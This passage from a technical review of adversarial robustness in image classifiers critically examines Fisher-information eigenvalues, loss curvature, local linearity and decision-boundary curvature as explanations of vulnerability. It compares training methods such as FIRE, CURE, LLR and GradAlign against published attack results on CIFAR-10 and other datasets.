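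Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the training and test attacks. That plausibly explains the network's behavior but raises doubts about the measure, because a quantity that does not depend on any attack should not track vulnerability to one attack closely and vulnerability to another barely at all. The difference in norms may explain part of the discrepancy, since the top eigenvalue describes the worst perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ length, while PGD here worked within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Even so, a standard attack could fool the network on most images after the eigenvalue had fallen by two-thirds.

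The comparison between architectures covers four CIFAR-10 networks, all with CW adversarial training:

| Network | Mean top eigenvalue | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The rank correlation between mean eigenvalue and attack success is 0.8 for CW and 0.4 for PGD, on a scale from −1 (one ordering reverses the other) to 1 (the orderings agree completely). This is weak evidence, because with only four networks a random ordering would reach 0.8 or more one time in six, and 0.4 or more three times in eight. VGG16 fits the expected pattern, since it has by far the lowest eigenvalue and was the hardest to fool with either attack. But the ViT, a transformer, has the second-lowest eigenvalue, and PGD fooled it most often.

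The eigenvalue also ranks these networks exactly as two simpler measures do. One is the size of the gradient at the image, which Zhang and colleagues use to estimate a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the output can change). The other is CLEVER, which takes the largest gradient found at 100 sampled points nearby. The Fisher and Lipschitz measures also rank individual images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.95 for four architectures on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Zhang and colleagues argue that the Fisher matrix is more informative because it also accounts for the network's uncertainty. In these comparisons, the added information did not change the order of the networks, and computing the Fisher measure on a ResNet18 took about 11 times as long as computing CLEVER.

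They also average the reciprocal of the eigenvalue over the images. This second summary does better, putting the four networks in exactly the order of CW success. However, a few images with eigenvalues close to zero can dominate an average of reciprocals. For VGG16 the average is 97,685.6, although the reciprocal of its mean eigenvalue is only about 11. The agreement with CW also fails on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. There the ViT has a higher reciprocal than ResNet18 (23.05 against 5.69), which should mean it is more robust, but CW fooled it slightly more often (65.22% against 62.07%).

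#### Predicting the order from the architecture

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict robustness from the architecture alone. A network's Jacobian is a product of its layers' Jacobians, so its norm is at most the product of their norms. From these bounds, they predicted that DenseNet121 would be the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B/16. They describe the measurements as largely consistent with this order, and DenseNet121 did have the highest eigenvalue. But VGG16, which they predicted would be the second least robust, was the most robust on every measure, and the rank correlation between the predicted order and PGD success is −0.4.

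The prediction relies mainly on the number of factors in each bound, but the size of those factors depends on the trained weights, and an upper bound can be far above the true value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that weights and training can change the order. VGG16 comes last in the reciprocal averages they report elsewhere for CIFAR-10, at 1.04 compared with 11.44 for the ViT, so architecture alone evidently doesn't determine its position.

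A small example confirms that the bound on the top eigenvalue needs the factor of 2 missing from the main text. With two equally likely classes, a single input number, and logit slopes of 1 and −1, the Fisher matrix is the single number 1, but the printed bound, $\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\lVert J\rVert^2$, is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. Restoring the factor makes the bound exactly 1. The omission doesn't affect the measured eigenvalues, because Zhang and colleagues computed them directly from the gradients.

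#### Comparing datasets

The mean eigenvalue is least reliable for comparisons between datasets. For ResNet18 it was 1.11 on ImageNet and 5.95 on a set of medical X-ray images, which should make the ImageNet network much harder to fool. But CW fooled it on 95.24% of images, against 37.08% for the medical network, and PGD succeeded almost every time on both. Similarly, Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, had a lower mean eigenvalue than CIFAR-10 (0.51 against 0.82) but a higher CW success rate (38.64% against 29.60%), though the differences were smaller.

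Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the data among their method's limitations. The number of classes could partly explain it, because more classes mean more possible errors and often a closer competing class. The eigenvalue measures how fast the probabilities move, but not how far they must move before the prediction changes.

Another difficulty is that many commercial systems don't provide gradients. Without them, Zhang and colleagues estimate the top eigenvalue by moving the image in random directions and recording the change in the output. For the medical data, this gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95. The estimate is so low because a random direction barely overlaps with the top eigenvector, which is also why random noise does little harm. The method still ranked the two datasets they compared in the same order.

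### Training with Fisher information

If a large eigenvalue causes vulnerability, training a network to have a smaller one should make it more robust. Shen and colleagues set out to do this, but their approximations removed most of the quantity they wanted to control. They first replaced the input Fisher matrix with the Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, which is smaller and easier to handle, and then replaced its largest eigenvalue with its trace. The resulting penalty is

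$$\mu \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{p_i},$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength. No derivative with respect to the input remains, so the penalty does not directly discourage a steep response to changes in the image. It discourages confidence. With ten classes and $\mu = 0.022$, the penalised loss on an image is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.30 and the other nine share the rest equally. Dividing all the logits by about five would produce the same fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.30 without moving the decision boundary at all.

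At that setting the MNIST network kept 98.8% accuracy, and the eigenvector attack fooled it on fewer than 10% of images even at an $\ell_2$ length of 6, a very large change. Three other one-step attacks fooled a similarly trained network on more than 60% of images at the same length. Since eigenvector and gradient steps perform almost equally well on ordinary networks, such a large gap suggests that the training mainly weakened the eigenvector attack.

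Shen and colleagues also ran nine attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and the mean distance rose under all of them, by 24% to 73%. The smallest rise was for DeepFool, which divides the gap between logits by its gradient and is therefore unaffected by a uniform rescaling of the logits. For a PGD attack, the mean $\ell_\infty$ distance rose from 0.073 to 0.110, a modest gain given that tests on MNIST commonly allow changes of up to 0.3. Shen and colleagues give no eigenvalues for the trained networks, so it is unclear whether the penalty suppressed the largest one.

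#### Penalising the Fisher-Rao distance

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, avoid the small-step approximation. Their method, FIRE, is a form of adversarial training that penalises the squared Fisher-Rao distance between the outputs for the clean image and the perturbed one. This is the length of the shortest path between two distributions $p$ and $q$ under the Fisher metric, and it has a simple formula:

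$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_i q_i}\Big).$$

It gives 0.87 for the two-class example, the same value as adding up many small steps. The natural comparison is TRADES, an established method that penalises the KL divergence between the same two outputs.

Picot and colleagues tested both methods with AutoAttack at 8/255 and averaged five runs. In a direct comparison, FIRE had a robust accuracy of 51.45% on CIFAR-10 and 26.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50.47% and 25.89% for TRADES. But this version of TRADES did not use its original training settings. In a second comparison, against established methods, TRADES had a higher robust accuracy than FIRE on CIFAR-10, at 52.12%, but its clean accuracy was about a point lower, at 84.79%. FIRE was faster to train.

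These differences are too small to establish that the Fisher-Rao distance is a better penalty. The two penalties also differ in strength. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the squared Fisher-Rao distance, so with the weights that Picot and colleagues chose (12 for FIRE and 6 for TRADES), FIRE penalises a small change in the output four times as heavily. For large changes, the KL divergence can grow without limit, while the squared distance cannot exceed $\pi^2$. Both methods also get most of their robustness from training on perturbed images, whichever distance they use.

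#### Setting the eigenvalue against the distance to another class

A large eigenvalue matters less when the output would have to move a long way to change the predicted class. Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, build this into their condition for robustness. Let $\delta$ be the Fisher-Rao distance from the network's output to the nearest output with a different top class. To resist all changes up to an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon$, they require, to a first approximation,

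$$\lambda_{\max} \le \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This criterion is better motivated than the eigenvalue alone, although it still assumes that the eigenvalue stays constant as the input changes. In the two-class example, it gives a safe radius of 1.34 for an input whose true distance to the boundary is 1, and 4.9 for the more confident input at a distance of 2. Shi-Garrier and colleagues acknowledge that the condition gives no guarantee for changes of a fixed size.

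Their training penalty departs from the condition in two ways. It pushes all the non-zero eigenvalues towards $\delta^2/\varepsilon^2$, even raising smaller ones, because they found this stricter requirement worked better in practice. It also replaces $\delta$ with the distance to the output that gives every class the same probability, which is easier to compute but can be larger than $\delta$. If one of ten classes has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the true $\delta$ is about 1.28 and the substitute is 1.85, so the penalty's target eigenvalue is about twice as large as the condition allows.

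Shi-Garrier and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit and AutoAttack with both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits. They report substantial improvements over a Jacobian penalty for medium-sized changes to the input, but claim an advantage over adversarial training only for large ones.

#### Adversarial training along the top eigenvector

In the most recent of these methods, Wei and colleagues use the top eigenvector to generate examples for adversarial training. Their structured confidence perturbation (SCP) takes the single signed step described earlier, with a limit of 8/255, and trains on both the original and the changed images. As published, the algorithm has no step for choosing between the eigenvector and its negative, so some of the changed images may be easier to classify than the originals. A companion method, single point perturbation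 (SPP), uses no eigenvectors and takes several gradient steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence.

Wei and colleagues also measured the top eigenvalue after training, so their study is the most direct test of the link between the eigenvalue and robustness. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack used an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, and the CW attack ran for only ten steps. PIFGSM and MIFGSM are variants of iterated FGSM.

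| Training method | Median top eigenvalue | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | 0.029 | 70.47% | 55.25% |
| SPP | 0.113 | 70.15% | 60.33% |
| PIFGSM | 0.133 | 64.22% | 48.37% |
| PGD | 0.144 | 62.37% | 46.20% |
| MIFGSM | 0.226 | 64.11% | 50.98% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 64.93% | 48.74% |

The two new methods have the lowest eigenvalues and the highest accuracy under attack. The rank correlation between lower eigenvalues and higher accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.6 across all six methods, but −0.4 among the four existing ones. Of those four, TRADES has the highest median eigenvalue, about twice that of PGD training, and the best accuracy under AutoAttack.

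The AutoAttack results are hard to compare with those for FIRE, which was tested with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 instead. An $\ell_\infty$ test is particularly important for SCP because SCP, like FGSM training, relies on single steps and so may give little robustness to PGD.

The most informative comparison is between SPP and SCP. SPP's median eigenvalue is about four times as high as SCP's, yet its accuracy is almost the same under AutoAttack and five percentage points higher under CW. On Tiny-ImageNet, SPP also did slightly better than SCP under AutoAttack with all three ResNet sizes that Wei and colleagues tested. They suggest that the top eigenvector is harder to estimate with 200 classes, and that several gradient steps are more robust to noise than a single step along an eigenvector.

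## Curvature of the loss in input space

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues model the loss instead of the output probabilities. In a two-class problem, the prediction flips when the loss reaches a specific level, so their model can relate the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation to the slope of the loss, its curvature, and how much it can rise before reaching that level.

### Bounds on the smallest fooling change

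Take an image that a two-class network classifies correctly. The prediction stays correct while the loss is below $\log 2$, so the loss can still rise by $c = \log 2 - \ell(x)$, the loss margin. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian $H$ (assumed positive), and $u$ the corresponding eigenvector. If the second-order approximation of the loss is exact, the smallest fooling change $r^*$ is the shortest $r$ for which $g^\top r + \tfrac12 r^\top H r \ge c$. Its $\ell_2$ length satisfies

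$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)\;\le\;\lVert r^*\rVert\;\le\;\frac{|g^\top u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g^\top u)^2}}-1\right).$$

To prove the lower bound, write $\alpha$ for the length of $r^*$. The slope can add at most $\lVert g\rVert\alpha$ to the loss, and the curvature at most $\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$. Together they must add at least $c$, so

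$$\lVert g\rVert\,\alpha + \tfrac12\nu\alpha^2 \ge c.$$

The left side grows with $\alpha$, so the positive solution of the corresponding equation is a lower bound on $\alpha$. The upper bound is how far one must move along $u$ alone, in whichever direction the loss rises, to raise it by $c$. The two bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to $u$.

With a gradient norm and a loss margin of 1, the lower bound is 1 at curvature 0, 0.73 at curvature 1 and 0.36 at curvature 10. (A margin of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. In the two-class problem, it cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69.) Other gradient norms give different values for the same margin:

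| Gradient norm | Curvature 0 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Along each row, the distance shrinks as curvature increases. This holds only for a fixed gradient and margin, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state. A linear loss with a gradient norm of 2 has a bound of 0.50, which is lower than the 0.73 of a loss with curvature 1 and a gradient norm of 1. At curvature 1, halving the gradient norm from 1 to 0.5 raises the bound to 1.00, as much as removing the curvature would. A network with lower curvature is therefore not necessarily more robust, even within the model.

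The bounds also apply to the distance under the quadratic model, not to the network's true distance. In the earlier two-class linear example, the gradient and the eigenvector are parallel, so the lower and upper bounds are equal. They are 1.17 for the input whose true distance to the boundary is 1, and 3.89 for the more confident input, whose true distance is 2. The lower bound exceeds the true distance in both cases because the curvature grows toward the boundary, while the quadratic model assumes constant curvature.

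### Measuring curvature over a finite step

A Hessian computed at a single point of a ReLU network is the Fisher matrix again, since the logits have zero second derivatives almost everywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to capture how the gradient changes across the neighbourhood that an attacker can reach. They therefore compared gradients at two points a distance $h$ apart along a direction $z$ of length 1:

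$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at the image and a slope of 5 beyond a kink at a distance of 0.01. The pointwise curvature at the image is zero. The curvature measured over a step of 0.1 is $(5-1)/0.1 = 40$, and over a step of 1 it is 4. Interpreting a finite-step curvature therefore requires knowing its step length, and values from studies that used different step lengths are not comparable.

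They used this estimate to examine a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after adversarial fine-tuning, in which an already trained network is trained on adversarial examples for a few more epochs (passes through the data), in this case 20. They chose fine-tuning over adversarial training from scratch to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training. A few eigenvalues, averaged over 100 test images, were large before fine-tuning and much smaller afterwards. After fine-tuning, a single-step attack also worked almost as well as one with many steps. At a limit of 4/255, the fine-tuned network had an accuracy of 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20 steps of PGD, while the original network had almost no accuracy left under PGD.

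After fine-tuning, the gradient also lined up more closely with the direction of greatest curvature. The average absolute cosine between the two rose from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. In the example with a gradient norm, margin and curvature of 1, this increase lowers the upper bound from 1.05 to 0.78, close to the lower bound of 0.73. The closer alignment might mean that the logits had become nearly linear, because with linear logits and two competing classes, all the curvature comes from the softmax and lies exactly along the gradient.

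### Penalising curvature directly

To test whether the flattening was only a side effect, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaced the adversarial examples with a curvature penalty, a method they call CURE. They started from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals the average of $\lVert Hz\rVert^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, most random directions would reveal little, so they used one direction where they expected high curvature, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. The penalty is

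$$\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2.$$

They set $h$ to 1.5 and gave pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where a step of that size would change each pixel by only 0.03 of a level. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each pixel by about 7/255, close to the usual attack limit of 8/255. The 0-to-1 scale seems more likely, because *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes CURE as a curvature penalty that uses the FGSM point.

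Twenty epochs of fine-tuning with this penalty raised a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. On a larger network, a WideResNet, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. CURE needed only two backward passes per training step, compared with about ten for adversarial training, but it reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 94.9% to 81.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.9% to 28.4%.

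Most of this gain remained under stronger attacks. The WideResNet's accuracy was 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% under a gradient-free attack. Croce and Hein later used AutoAttack and measured 33.70% for the ResNet-18 and 38.50% for the WideResNet, a drop of less than three percentage points in each case. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% in the same tests.

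Part of CURE's shortfall came from the training settings. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacked the published CURE WideResNet and measured 37.57% robust accuracy. They then retrained WideResNets of the same depth with CURE and with adversarial training, using a better learning-rate schedule and a smooth activation function. Robust accuracy rose to 45.43% for CURE and 48.79% for adversarial training, a gap of about three points.

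Robust accuracy has since nearly doubled, from 38.50% for the CURE WideResNet to 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model. CURE is now about 15 points below the average of the 98 robust models that Bunzel examined. It still matters for the curvature explanation because it was a test of whether a curvature penalty alone could produce robustness.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works mainly by lowering curvature. But CURE's penalty is the squared difference between two gradients, so a network can also reduce it by shrinking both. Halving every gradient divides the penalty by four, even if the loss bends as much as before relative to its slope. CURE's success could therefore come from smaller gradients, and testing this requires measuring gradient size and curvature separately.

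### Separating curvature from gradient size

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) measure normalised curvature, which they define as the largest absolute eigenvalue of the input Hessian (its spectral norm) divided by the norm of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant scales both norms equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

They lowered this ratio through the architecture. Their low-curvature network uses a smooth activation function whose sharpness is adjustable, and training includes a penalty on that sharpness. Other modifications limit how much each layer can stretch its input. Nothing in the method penalises the gradient of the loss directly. They compared this network with others on CIFAR-100, using PGD with small $\ell_2$ limits:

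| ResNet-18 training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at 0.1 | Accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.66 | 6,062 | 270.9 | 37.55% | 16.11% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.04 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 39.72% | 17.66% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.86 | 777 | 89.5 | 61.06% | 38.09% |
| CURE | 8.86 | 979 | 116.3 | 61.28% | 39.04% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.87 | 154 | 25.3 | 63.36% | 42.70% |
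| Adversarial training | 7.99 | 501 | 63.8 | 64.70% | 44.98% |

In the low-curvature network, normalised curvature fell to about a quarter of its value in the standard network, while the gradient norm rose slightly. Accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1 improved by only two points. The quadratic model predicts a larger improvement. With the average gradient and Hessian norms and a loss margin of $\log 2$, the lower bound on the fooling distance rises by about two-thirds. This calculation is crude, since a few images can dominate an average Hessian norm, but the measured improvement is still very small for such a large fall in curvature.

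CURE and the gradient penalty both reduced the gradient norm to the same value, less than half the original. The two networks were almost equally robust at every perturbation size tested, although the gradient-penalty network had lower curvature on both measures. This suggests that much of CURE's benefit comes from smaller gradients.

Curvature made a difference once the gradients were small. Adding the low-curvature architecture to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at a limit of 0.05, 2.3 points at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2, even though the gradient norm was slightly higher. The quadratic model predicts this pattern, because the slope's contribution to the loss grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the curvature's contribution grows with the square of that size.

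The tests averaged results over two training runs. They limited input changes to a size of 0.2, well below the 0.5 usual for CIFAR-10, and curvature may matter more for larger changes. PGD tends to work better on a smoother loss. If it missed more adversarial examples on the standard network than on the low-curvature one, the comparison understates the benefit of lower curvature.

#### Why the two tend to fall together

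Cross-entropy links curvature to slope even when the logits are perfectly linear. In an appendix, Qin and colleagues prove an inequality which implies that, for linear logits,

$$r^\top H r \;\ge\; p_y\,(g^\top r)^2,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Along the gradient, the curvature is therefore at least $p_y\lVert g\rVert^2$. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and its loss has a gradient norm of 2, the curvature is at least 3.6, however smooth the network is.

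Srinivas and colleagues' results are consistent with such a minimum. The standard network's Hessian norm was 6,062, far above its squared gradient norm of about 387, so its curvature could fall a lot without the gradient shrinking. With the low-curvature architecture and the gradient penalty combined, the values were 154 and 97, so curvature could fall much less on its own. The comparison is approximate because these values are averages. Any penalty that pushes curvature below the minimum must also shrink the gradient.

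Penalising only the gradient can also reduce curvature. Srinivas and colleagues found that it reduced the Hessian norm by a factor of almost eight, and they suggest that this is because one part of the Hessian consists of products of first derivatives. An intervention on either the gradient or the curvature therefore usually changes the other.

### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a measure that covers the whole permitted region:

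$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\,\big|.$$

This is the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the loss makes within the attack limit. Unlike the quadratic model, it requires no assumption about the shape of the loss, and it gives a bound that holds for the actual network:

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

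The bound follows at once from adding and subtracting the straight-line prediction. It again contains a slope term as well as a nonlinearity term.

Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), uses several gradient steps to find the change $\delta$ at which the straight-line prediction is worst, and penalises both terms there. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the larger of their two networks reached 52.81% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training and 45.51% for CURE on the same architecture. Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% with AutoAttack, and the network was the only one of the 49 models they tested whose robust accuracy did not fall. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% with two steps per training update, while adversarial training reached 39.7% with 30. At the much larger limit of 16/255, both reached only about 6%.

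Qin and colleagues also trained networks with the penalty on $\gamma$ alone:

| Penalty | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity only | 49.38% | 41.30% |
| Nonlinearity and slope | 51.13% | 47.00% |

Nonlinearity alone accounts for most of the robustness here, which seems to contradict the results for the low-curvature network. But a small $\gamma$ also forces the slope to be small. For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues prove that

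$$|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+|e(\delta)|\big)},$$

where $e(\delta)$ is the error of a quadratic approximation. If $p_y$ is 0.9, $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the error is negligible, the gradient can predict a rise in loss of no more than 0.15. The penalty on $\gamma$ therefore lowers both quantities, even without its second term.

LLR also resembles adversarial training in that, with suitable weights, it minimises an upper bound on the loss of a perturbed image. The measure $\gamma$ contains the perturbed loss, $\ell(x+\delta)$, and the clean loss plus the two penalty terms is never smaller than this loss. LLR's success is good evidence that a nearly linear loss with a small slope is robust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of linearity.

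### Smoother activations and the curvature rate

The activation function offers another way to change curvature. For a network with one hidden layer, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, derive the input Hessian of the single logit $f(x) = w_2^\top\sigma(W_1x)$:

$$\nabla^2 f(x) = W_1^\top\operatorname{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)W_1.$$

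Here $W_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the two layers, $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the activation function, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. They combine this expression with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' bounds to argue that activations with small second derivatives should make networks more robust, but state that they do not prove this rigorously.

They tested the idea only on adversarially trained networks. Activations with higher curvature did produce larger top eigenvalues. They also increased robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but stagnates or declines on test images as adversarial training continues. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test robust accuracy was 45.1 points with LiSHT, the activation with the highest curvature, and 7.2 points with SiLU, the activation with the lowest.

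Most of this difference came from the training images, where robust accuracy fell from 92.27% with LiSHT to 56.15% with SiLU. On test images, SiLU had 48.91% robust accuracy at the end of training and ReLU had 49.25%. On CIFAR-100, SiLU ended well ahead of ReLU, at 24.29% against 18.81%. But when training stopped at each network's best point, ReLU was level with SiLU on CIFAR-100 (25.91% against 25.82%) and ahead of it on CIFAR-10 (51.06% against 49.41%). Smoother activations prevented a late loss of robustness but did not raise the best level reached. Singla and colleagues compared eigenvalues but not gradient norms, so gradient norms may also have changed along with curvature.

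*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes a measure that uses derivatives beyond the second. If $\lVert D^nf\rVert$ is the size of the $n$th derivative with respect to the input, the curvature rate is the slope of the line that best fits $\log\lVert D^nf\rVert$ against $n$, usually for the first four derivatives. A function whose derivatives double in size at each order has a rate of $\log 2$. Multiplying the function by a constant leaves the rate unchanged, as with normalised curvature, but changing the input units shifts it. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 lowers the rate by $\log 255$, about 5.5, so its sign has no meaning by itself. This makes it hard to interpret Poschl's finding that good networks had a rate of about −3 on MNIST and between 1.5 and 2 on a two-dimensional toy problem.

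Poschl also trained MNIST networks with penalties on these derivatives. One version penalised the first four derivatives, including the gradient, and another penalised only the second to fourth. Both kept accuracy at about 99.3% and had a lower curvature rate than networks trained with a method that seeks flat minima in weight space. The confidence of the version that penalised the gradient also matched its accuracy more closely. Poschl did not run adversarial attacks and left robustness for future work, so there is not yet evidence linking the curvature rate to adversarial vulnerability.

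A lower rate was also not always better, since both the rate and the accuracy fell as Poschl trained on digits with more of the labels wrong. With 20% of the labels wrong, penalising the gradient alone gave the lowest rate in that comparison but an accuracy of 89.4%, compared with about 95% for penalties on the second to fourth derivatives.

### When local linearity breaks down

Because FGSM takes a single step, adversarial training with it depends on local linearity and can fail suddenly when that linearity disappears. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked such a failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

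To measure linearity, they computed the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit. Its average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the gradients went from nearly parallel to nearly perpendicular. *SORA* (2026) describes the effect along the gradient, where the loss rises at first but falls again beyond some step size. This requires high curvature in the gradient direction, and a full FGSM step then overshoots the peak.

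Qin and colleagues saw the same association with weak attacks. Adversarial training with one or two PGD steps produced networks with 0.0% robust accuracy and $\gamma$ around 10. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Penalizing $\gamma$ alone, also with two steps, gave 44.50% robust accuracy.

Shorter steps can delay the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that an earlier remedy, starting FGSM from a random point, helps because it makes the average change shorter, and the straight-line approximation is better over shorter distances. Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. They also showed that the random start doesn't need to make the training examples more varied, which researchers had thought was why it worked. Restricting PGD training to the corners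 of the permitted cube, where FGSM examples also lie, left robust accuracy unchanged at about 50.5%.

The failure does not require a deep network. In a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, one filter became an edge detector that amplified small noise, and its weights grew much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

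Andriushchenko and Flammarion then added a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point parallel. Unlike CURE, GradAlign depends only on the gradients' directions, not their size. It prevented catastrophic overfitting, even when they trained at a limit of 32/255. But they combined it with adversarial training, which itself tends to shrink gradients. The result therefore establishes that linearity keeps the one-step attack effective during training, but not that linearity is enough to make a network robust. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, used a simple network and found that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

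Linearity appears to break down before robust accuracy drops. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before the drop. Accuracy under PGD then fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Images with the smallest gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit tended to fail first.

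This order of events is consistent with curvature contributing indirectly to vulnerability. Once the loss curves too sharply, the single-step attack stops finding adversarial examples, so the network is effectively training on harmless images. It then becomes vulnerable for the same reason an ordinary network is, because it lacks effective adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues' low-curvature network, which had neither adversarial training nor a gradient penalty, was almost as vulnerable as the standard one.

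## Curvature of the decision boundary

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes the curvature of the loss but not the decision boundary, so differences in confidence cannot distort comparisons of boundary distance or boundary curvature between networks.

### The shape operator and the sign of curvature

Take an image of class $i$ and a rival class $j$, and let $F = z_i - z_j$ be the gap between their logits. The boundary is the surface $F = 0$, and $F$ is positive on the image's side of it. At each boundary point, the vector $N = \nabla F/\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ has length 1, is perpendicular to the surface and points to the image's side. A small step along a flat boundary leaves $N$ unchanged, while a step along a bent one turns it. The shape operator is the linear map from the step to the turn, with the sign reversed. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions and its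 eigenvalues the principal curvatures, of which a CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071, one fewer than the number of inputs. Along any direction $v$ of length 1 in the surface, the curvature is

$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^\top\,\nabla^2 F\,v}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert}.$$

A constant that multiplies the logits cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The reciprocal of the curvature's absolute value is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction.

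In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and the curvature formula gives zero even where many small creases add up to a large bend. Researchers therefore use smooth activation functions or compare gradients over a finite step, as they do for the loss.

Positive curvature bends the boundary round the image, while negative curvature makes it bulge towards the image and fall away on either side. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at a distance of 1 and the boundary follows a circle of radius 5. The distance an attacker must travel then depends on the direction:

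| Angle from the shortest path | Flat boundary | Curvature +0.2 | Curvature −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 90° | never reached | 3.00 | never reached |

Positive curvature lets a perturbation of a given size reach the boundary in more directions, but the shortest distance is 1 in every column. Positive curvature at the nearest point cannot exceed the reciprocal of that distance. If the radius of a positively curved boundary were less than 1, some other part of the circle would be closer to the image than the supposed nearest point.

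### Random noise and universal perturbations

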